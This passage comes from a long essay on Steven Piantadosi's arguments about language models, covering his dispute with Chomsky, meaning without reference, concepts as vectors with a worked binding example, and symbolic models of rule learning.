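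Piantadosi agreed that nobody knows how the models produce grammatical sentences, but he denied that a scientific theory has to be intuitively comprehensible. There may be no simple explanation for a share's price, and the same may be true of language. This is a striking position for someone whose counting program fits on three lines and shows exactly why each object adds one word. He also made the same objection to Chomsky's theory, since no one has explained how its principles are encoded in brains or genomes. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the networks easier to understand.

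Katzir wanted a theory of language to explain why some patterns recur across the world's languages. Whether "Every boy smokes" is true, for example, depends only on what boys do. Replacing "every" with another quantifier could in principle make the sentence mean "there are more boys than smokers", which also depends on smokers who are not boys, but no language seems to have such a quantifier. Katzir also noted that sound patterns never work like palindromes. Piantadosi answered that more general principles can explain the restriction on quantifiers, and that memory limits may explain the missing palindromes. Children can learn mirror-image sequences, and so can monkeys, though with much more difficulty. These explanations are plausible alternatives to innate grammar, but they don't come from the language models, so if they are right, a trained network is at most part of a theory of language.

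He also complained that generative linguists rarely build working versions of their theories or test them against rivals. A version of GPT-2 had scored nearly 90 per cent on SyntaxGym, a set of grammatical tests, and as far as he could tell no one had tested a minimalist grammar on it. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, attributes the field's crisis to its limited social ambitions and thinks rigour has little to do with it.

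Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They cite Piantadosi as an example of one extreme, the view that linguistic theory has proved useless or worse for building systems that use language. At the other are linguists who consider the models irrelevant. Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models do learn hierarchical structure, which undermines old claims about what statistics can't do, but that linguistics still offers the best description of what speakers know. Researchers who look for grammar inside a network need linguists' categories to know what to look for.

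This seems the most defensible reading of the evidence, and Piantadosi's chapter is closer to it than the title suggests. He credits Chomsky's tradition with discovering puzzling classes of sentences that any theory has to explain. He also expects that models which handle pronouns correctly contain something similar to the principles linguists proposed, though these would not be innate or take the form linguists predicted.

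### What he says about his reasons

Piantadosi has not described changing his mind in the chapter or in his longer interviews. When Guan and colleagues spoke to him in autumn 2022, he recalled reading Steven Pinker's *The Language Instinct* at school and then studying linguistics and mathematics. Asked about future research, he talked about testing program learners against human behaviour and comparing people with other primates. Neural networks did not come up, although by then he had written about meaning in language models with Felix Hill. He comes nearest to naming an influence in the chapter's acknowledgements, where he thanks Hill for his Twitter posts, especially those on emergence and early neural network research.

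The reasons Piantadosi gives are mostly about performance. In the Santa Fe Institute's 2024 podcast *The relationship between language and thought*, he discussed the English rule that lets a speaker put one sentence inside another with "that", as in "Mary doubted that John believed that I drank coffee today". ChatGPT is not given this rule and has to learn something like it, but he said this "doesn't negate the existence of that rule" in people's minds. His complaint is that no account made of rules comes close to what the models can do. This is a weaker claim than saying that rules are the wrong kind of thing to look for, and his earlier models had also learned their rules from data.

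### Language without much reasoning

Piantadosi's last major disagreement with Chomsky was over Chomsky's view that language is primarily an instrument of thought. In 2023 Piantadosi argued that language and thought are separable, because language models wrote fluently but often failed at logical reasoning. Slator's *How Large Language Models Prove Chomsky Wrong with Steven Piantadosi* (2023) reports the same judgement, and Piantadosi repeated it in the podcast a year later. He also pointed out that some patients who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do mathematics or play chess, and that brain scans show little activity in the language regions during such tasks.

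His judgement of the models' reasoning is now out of date. At the 2025 ICPC, the top programming contest for university students, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The weak reasoning of the 2023 and 2024 models was therefore not a permanent limit on systems built from language models. A narrower argument for separating language from thought still holds, because the earlier models show that a system can have good grammar without reasoning well, and the evidence from patients does not depend on AI.

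The separation also helps explain how Piantadosi could favour networks for language without giving up symbols for thought. His early programs were models of thinking, and the chapter is about grammar. In discussing Chomsky's view there, he lists one of his own papers among the arguments that thought has a compositional, language-like structure. He does not say in the chapter that networks have refuted this idea, and their success with grammar alone would not refute it.

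## Concepts as vectors, and what remains of the symbols

Piantadosi began applying the neural view to meaning before he wrote about Chomsky. In August 2022, Piantadosi and Hill argued that language models probably have some of what gives human words their meaning, even if they learn only from text. They were answering the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who hold that meaning needs reference, a connection between words and things in the world. In 2020, Bender and Koller had imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people and learns to use their words correctly. If the octopus were asked to pick out a coconut, it would not know which object to choose. Learning which other words go with "coconut" would not help, because the octopus doesn't know what those words refer to either.

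Piantadosi and Hill replied that many meaningful words have no referent. Nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine, and "justice" doesn't pick out an object. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. People would still call something a stamp if it were made of glass or too small to see, as long as someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a word's meaning is mostly its conceptual role. Researchers therefore have to examine how a language model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has meanings, and the fact that it has never seen a coconut doesn't settle the question.

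They cited evidence that models trained only on text recover much of the geometry of colour space, and that a few examples linking words to actual colours are enough to line up the rest. In the seasons example from Piantadosi's 2020 work, every symbol could move round by one place and all the facts would still hold. A few links to the world might be enough to settle what the symbols in such a system refer to, but the system does seem to need them. Piantadosi and Hill left room for this by treating reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others.

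*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects Piantadosi and Hill's position even for "and", maintaining that the word has no meaning when a language model produces it. "And" suits a conceptual role theory well because it doesn't refer to anything. A more specific difficulty, raised in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), is that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inference and composition. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence was about similarity, which is less demanding. In Piantadosi's own 2020 model, a structure counted as "and" only if it gave the right truth value every time.

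Others defend the models while still holding that words refer to things. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models trained on that community's texts may be able to refer in much the same way, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The same work cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

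### One vector for each concept

Two years later, *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument from words to concepts in general. The idea that concepts are points in a space has a long history in psychology. Roger Shepard turned people's similarity judgments into maps, and recovered the colour wheel from ratings of pairs of colours. The information in such a map is in the distances and directions between points, not in the individual coordinates.

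Psychologists have disagreed about what concepts are partly because people do such different things with them. Piantadosi and colleagues proposed that the mind stores a single vector for each concept, with perhaps thousands or millions of entries, and projects it through a different function for each task. It would use one projection of "dog" to judge how similar dogs are to wolves, and another to produce a definition. Learning adjusts the stored vectors to work well across all the tasks, so what someone learns in one task can help in another.

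| Use of a concept | Example | Evidence that vectors can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging similarity | People accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird" | Distances between word vectors learned from text match many human judgments |
| Seeing relations | "Car" is to "cars" as "apple" is to "apples" | Apple + cars − car gives roughly apples |
| Holding a theory | What makes a crowd a parade | Language models seem to learn networks of related terms |
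| Giving a definition | Ravioli are small cases of pasta with a filling | Models can turn a word's vector into a definition, and a definition into a vector |
| Following a program | Counting, or taking a derivative | Networks can learn some programs and encode them in their activity or parameters |

The evidence in the table comes from many different models, and nobody had built one that did everything through a shared set of vectors. The evidence is thin for concepts that people make up on the spot, such as "things to give someone who has just published a book", where the authors relied partly on their own informal trials with language models. They noted that other geometric methods match human analogies better than the addition and subtraction in the second row. The article makes a good case that vectors *could* support all these uses, but it doesn't establish that human concepts work this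 way.

### Storing facts by multiplication

Representing a structured thought takes more than similarity between vectors. If a mind represented "the lightning caused the fire" by adding the vectors for its words, "the fire caused the lightning" would have the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest at one point that addition might be enough to bind "cause" to its arguments, but for this reason that seems too optimistic.

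Vector-symbolic architectures, which represent symbols as long vectors and combine them by arithmetic, solve the problem with multiplication. The article illustrates this with US presidents and the states where they were born. Each president and each state gets a random vector, and in the simplest version every entry is +1 or −1. To record that Lyndon Johnson was born in Texas, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. It does the same for George Washington and Virginia and adds the results:

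```
memory = (Texas ⊙ Johnson) + (Virginia ⊙ Washington)
```

To find out where Johnson was born, it multiplies the memory by Johnson:

```
memory ⊙ Johnson = Texas + (Virginia ⊙ Washington ⊙ Johnson)
```

Johnson disappears from the first term because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. The article uses division for this step, but with entries of +1 and −1 the two operations give the same result, so, as *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations* (2022) explains, one operation can both bind and unbind. The second term is noise that resembles none of the stored vectors. Here is the whole calculation with eight entries:

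```
Texas                   +1 −1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1
Johnson                 +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1
Virginia                −1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 −1
Washington              +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1

Texas ⊙ Johnson         +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1
Virginia ⊙ Washington   −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 +1 +1
memory                   0  0 −2 +2  0 −2  0 +2
memory ⊙ Johnson         0  0 +2 +2  0 −2  0 −2
```

The system then compares the last line with each stored vector by multiplying corresponding entries and averaging the products. The result is 1 for Texas and 0 for the other three, so the answer is Texas.

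Random vectors rarely cancel so neatly, so working systems use long ones. The similarity of two unrelated vectors with d entries is the average of d products, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each product has a variance of 1, so the average has a variance of 1/d, and the typical size of a chance similarity is the square root of that, 1/√d. This is 0.35 for eight dimensions, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues (2022), in *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks*, give the same formula and generally use more than 10,000 dimensions.

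Each additional fact in the memory adds noise. With 50 facts, the 49 irrelevant ones contribute noise of about √(49/d), where d is the number of dimensions. That is 0.7 in 100 dimensions and 0.07 in 10,000. The right answer has a similarity of about 1, so noise can easily hide it in 100 dimensions but not in 10,000. If these systems can also shuffle a vector's entries in a fixed way, which can mark order, they can store lists, trees and graphs.

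In a system that represents concepts as vectors, the symbol for Texas is a pattern spread over thousands of numbers. Piantadosi still explains the pattern's meaning by its conceptual role, and he and his colleagues treat the scheme as a Church encoding of symbols in vector arithmetic. They say their proposal does not oppose symbolic theories, and they present vectors as a way to combine the strengths of earlier accounts.

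A comparison with his 2020 article suggests a large change that he doesn't describe himself. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system: the problem it solves, the representations and algorithms it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. In 2020 the representations were trees of S and K, and a network was a way to implement them. In 2024 Piantadosi and colleagues placed vectors themselves at the middle level. They wrote that the vectors' entries might correspond to the activity of neurons, but not necessarily directly.

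This makes it harder to say why concepts should be vectors. Many simple systems can encode any computation, including the S and K rules. The authors' main reason for preferring vectors is that they plausibly capture neural activity, but the authors admit that it is unclear whether an entry should correspond to a synapse, a neuron or a whole brain region.

They also acknowledged that no existing model covered the full range of human conceptual abilities, and that the language models of 2024 still struggled with causal reasoning and analogy (reasoning in particular has improved greatly since). They added that modern networks need far more data than people seem to.

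The most serious technical problem is that the article's two kinds of vector conflict. Random vectors are useful for storing facts because they are all dissimilar, whereas vectors that capture similarity must place related concepts close together. Suppose Johnson and Washington, both presidents, had a similarity of 0.9, which means that 95 per cent of their entries agree. Washington ⊙ Johnson would then consist almost entirely of +1s, and multiplying Virginia by it would leave Virginia nearly unchanged. A query for Johnson's birthplace would return Texas with a strength of 1 and Virginia with a strength of 0.9. Piantadosi and colleagues suggested that each task might use its own projection of the stored vector, so that one projection could keep similar concepts together while another separated them, but they left this for future work.

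### Looking for symbols inside language models

The article also left open whether trained language models bind symbols in anything like this way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found evidence that they do. They used tensor products, a scheme from their co-author Paul Smolensky that Piantadosi had drawn on in 2020, to bind each word to its position in a sentence. They trained a simple tensor-product formula to imitate the internal states of seven language models. When they replaced the real states with the formula's output, the models' behaviour changed little.

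They also edited the states directly. While OpenAI's GPT-OSS was processing "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, this worked 90 per cent of the time on average.

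McCoy and colleagues concluded that these networks contain symbols, but only approximately, because some edits failed, which would not happen in a true symbol system. The result supports Piantadosi's suggestion that symbols can be patterns in vectors, and it addresses the structure that critics of language models had asked about, not only similarity. However, the researchers had to guess in advance which positions mattered, and they tested narrow tasks. Their method also cannot identify which of the major vector-symbolic schemes a model uses, because all of them are special cases of the fitted formula.

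### The case for keeping a language of thought

The philosophers Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town* (2022), argue that the evidence for a language of thought has grown stronger since Fodor. They list six properties that such a language tends to have:

- separate parts, so that one can delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact;
- roles that stay the same whatever fills them, as "John" and "Mary" can swap places in "John loves Mary";
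- predicates that apply to arguments;
- logical operators such as "not" and "or";
- availability for automatic inference;
- abstract content, such as "bottle" without any particular shape.

A mental format could have some of these properties without the others, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that they repeatedly occur together, even in perception and in infants, where natural language can't be the explanation. For example, people who have seen several objects may forget whether a book was open or closed but remember its colour, or they may attach a feature of one object to another. Such errors are easier to explain if the mind stores objects and features as separate symbols than if it stores each object as a single picture.

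They also cite experiments in which people picked the odd shape out of a group. French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults without formal schooling all behaved more like a model that lists geometric properties as symbols than like several neural networks. They draw too on Piantadosi's own 2016 experiments with "wudsy", in which models with a full set of logical operators matched people best.

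Their objection to tensor products also applies to the presidents example. The sentence "Johnson was born in Texas" contains the word "Texas" as an identifiable part. Texas ⊙ Johnson has no such part, and is no more similar to Texas than a random vector is. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this to mean that vectors only simulate how symbols combine. But unbinding recovers Texas, with some noise. McCoy and colleagues also found that their formula usually predicted how a model would represent a word in a position that the formula had never been fitted to, which is possible only if the model keeps words and positions systematically distinct. Vectors therefore seem to keep the parts but store them differently.

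The two sides partly agree. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the mind may also use images, maps and network-like systems, and allow that future networks might match symbolic models on their own data. Attah and Machery reply that accepting these other formats weakens the case, because they might explain the same evidence. The philosopher Chalmers's commentary on the article, *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, separates the claim that thoughts have structure from the claim that thinking is computation over symbols. Chalmers accepts the first claim but opposes the second. Piantadosi's vectors clearly fit the first. Whether they fit the second depends on whether the mind handles them in neat steps, as in the presidents example, or in some less orderly way.

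In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues challenge an argument psychologists used to make, that people must think in symbols because they combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce endless new sentences and learn rules from a few examples. Neural networks now do all three to a considerable degree. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Networks can also learn from a few examples after training on many small learning problems, a method called meta-learning.

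Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such behaviour no longer shows that the mind's own procedures are symbolic. They still consider symbols useful for describing the problems minds solve, and point out that the networks learned from data, including code and mathematics, that symbolic systems had produced. Their argument weakens Fodor's original case more than it weakens the case made by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who deliberately made little use of Fodor's arguments and relied on finer details, such as which features people forget.

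### Programs with and without a language model

Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked with Piantadosi on number words and "wudsy", has instead kept the symbols explicit and used a language model to help find them. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, a language model proposes several hypotheses from the examples so far, each written both as an English description and as a Python program. A separate procedure scores them by Bayes' rule, favouring short descriptions and programs that give the right results. When a new example arrives, the language model revises the hypotheses and the procedure scores them again.

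This combination reproduces some human mistakes. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to decide that the category is "numbers around 30", and they stick to this even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The order of the numbers affected the model in the same way. A network makes the guesses, but the system learns a program that one can read and run, as in Piantadosi's early work.

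Piantadosi had not given up explicit programs either. In August 2024, just before the September issue that carried the article on vectors, he published a new symbolic model with Joshua Rule, a co-author of that article, and others. Their paper, *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule et al., 2024), studied how people learn rules that turn one list of numbers into another. A simple rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. A harder one returns the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements.

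The researchers wrote 250 such rules and recruited 498 people online, but excluded 106 who appeared not to be trying. Each participant worked on ten rules, with eleven attempts at each. On each attempt, they typed the output for a new list and then saw the correct answer. The main analysis covered 100 of the rules and 389 people. On average, they gave the right output 52 per cent of the time, from 4 per cent on the hardest rule to 87 per cent on the easiest. Of the 259 participants who described their programming experience clearly, 58 per cent had none, and they did almost as well as the rest.

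The new model addressed the old problem that program search has no gradient to follow. It used eight "metaprimitives", operations that revise a program instead of forming part of the final one. For the doubling rule, the model first memorizes the examples. One metaprimitive then splits each example into a first step and a remainder, and another compares the resulting lines and replaces whatever differs with a variable:

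```
f[1, 3, 9, 7]  =  1, 1, then f[3, 9, 7]
f[3, 9, 7]     =  3, 3, then f[9, 7]

f[x, rest]     =  x, x, then f[rest]
```

The last line is the rule. The search is still partly random, but a short series of revisions can reach a program that would take a very long time to find piece by piece.

With 500,000 search steps per attempt, both this model and an older one that regrows random pieces of programs performed about as well as people. When the researchers cut the budget to 5,000 steps, the older model did much worse, while the new one kept at least 84 per cent of its earlier success in learning rules. Half of people's answers took less than about 15 seconds, and three-quarters less than about 30. The researchers estimated that people who answer slowly would take 3,000 to 6,000 steps if each step lasted 5 to 10 milliseconds, but only 30 to 60 if each lasted between half a second and a second.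 Even with 20 steps, the new model still performed within the human range. Codex, OpenAI's programming model based on GPT-3, did only about as well as people at the 25th percentile.

The model still struggled with recursion. It found recursive solutions to recursive problems in only 34 per cent of runs, and it failed on some that people found fairly easy, such as reversing a list. The researchers had also chosen most of the 100 rules to suit the kinds of reasoning built into the metaprimitives. The results therefore show that the right metaprimitives can greatly reduce the computation needed for search, but they do not show that people have these particular metaprimitives or how people would acquire them.

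Piriyakulkij and colleagues later ran their hybrid on all 250 rules. With five proposals at a time from the language model, it matched human accuracy far better than Rule and colleagues' model did with 500,000 search steps. These figures don't directly compare effort, because the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code. Nobody can fully list that prior knowledge, unlike the short set of operations that Rule and colleagues' model starts with, which anyone can inspect.
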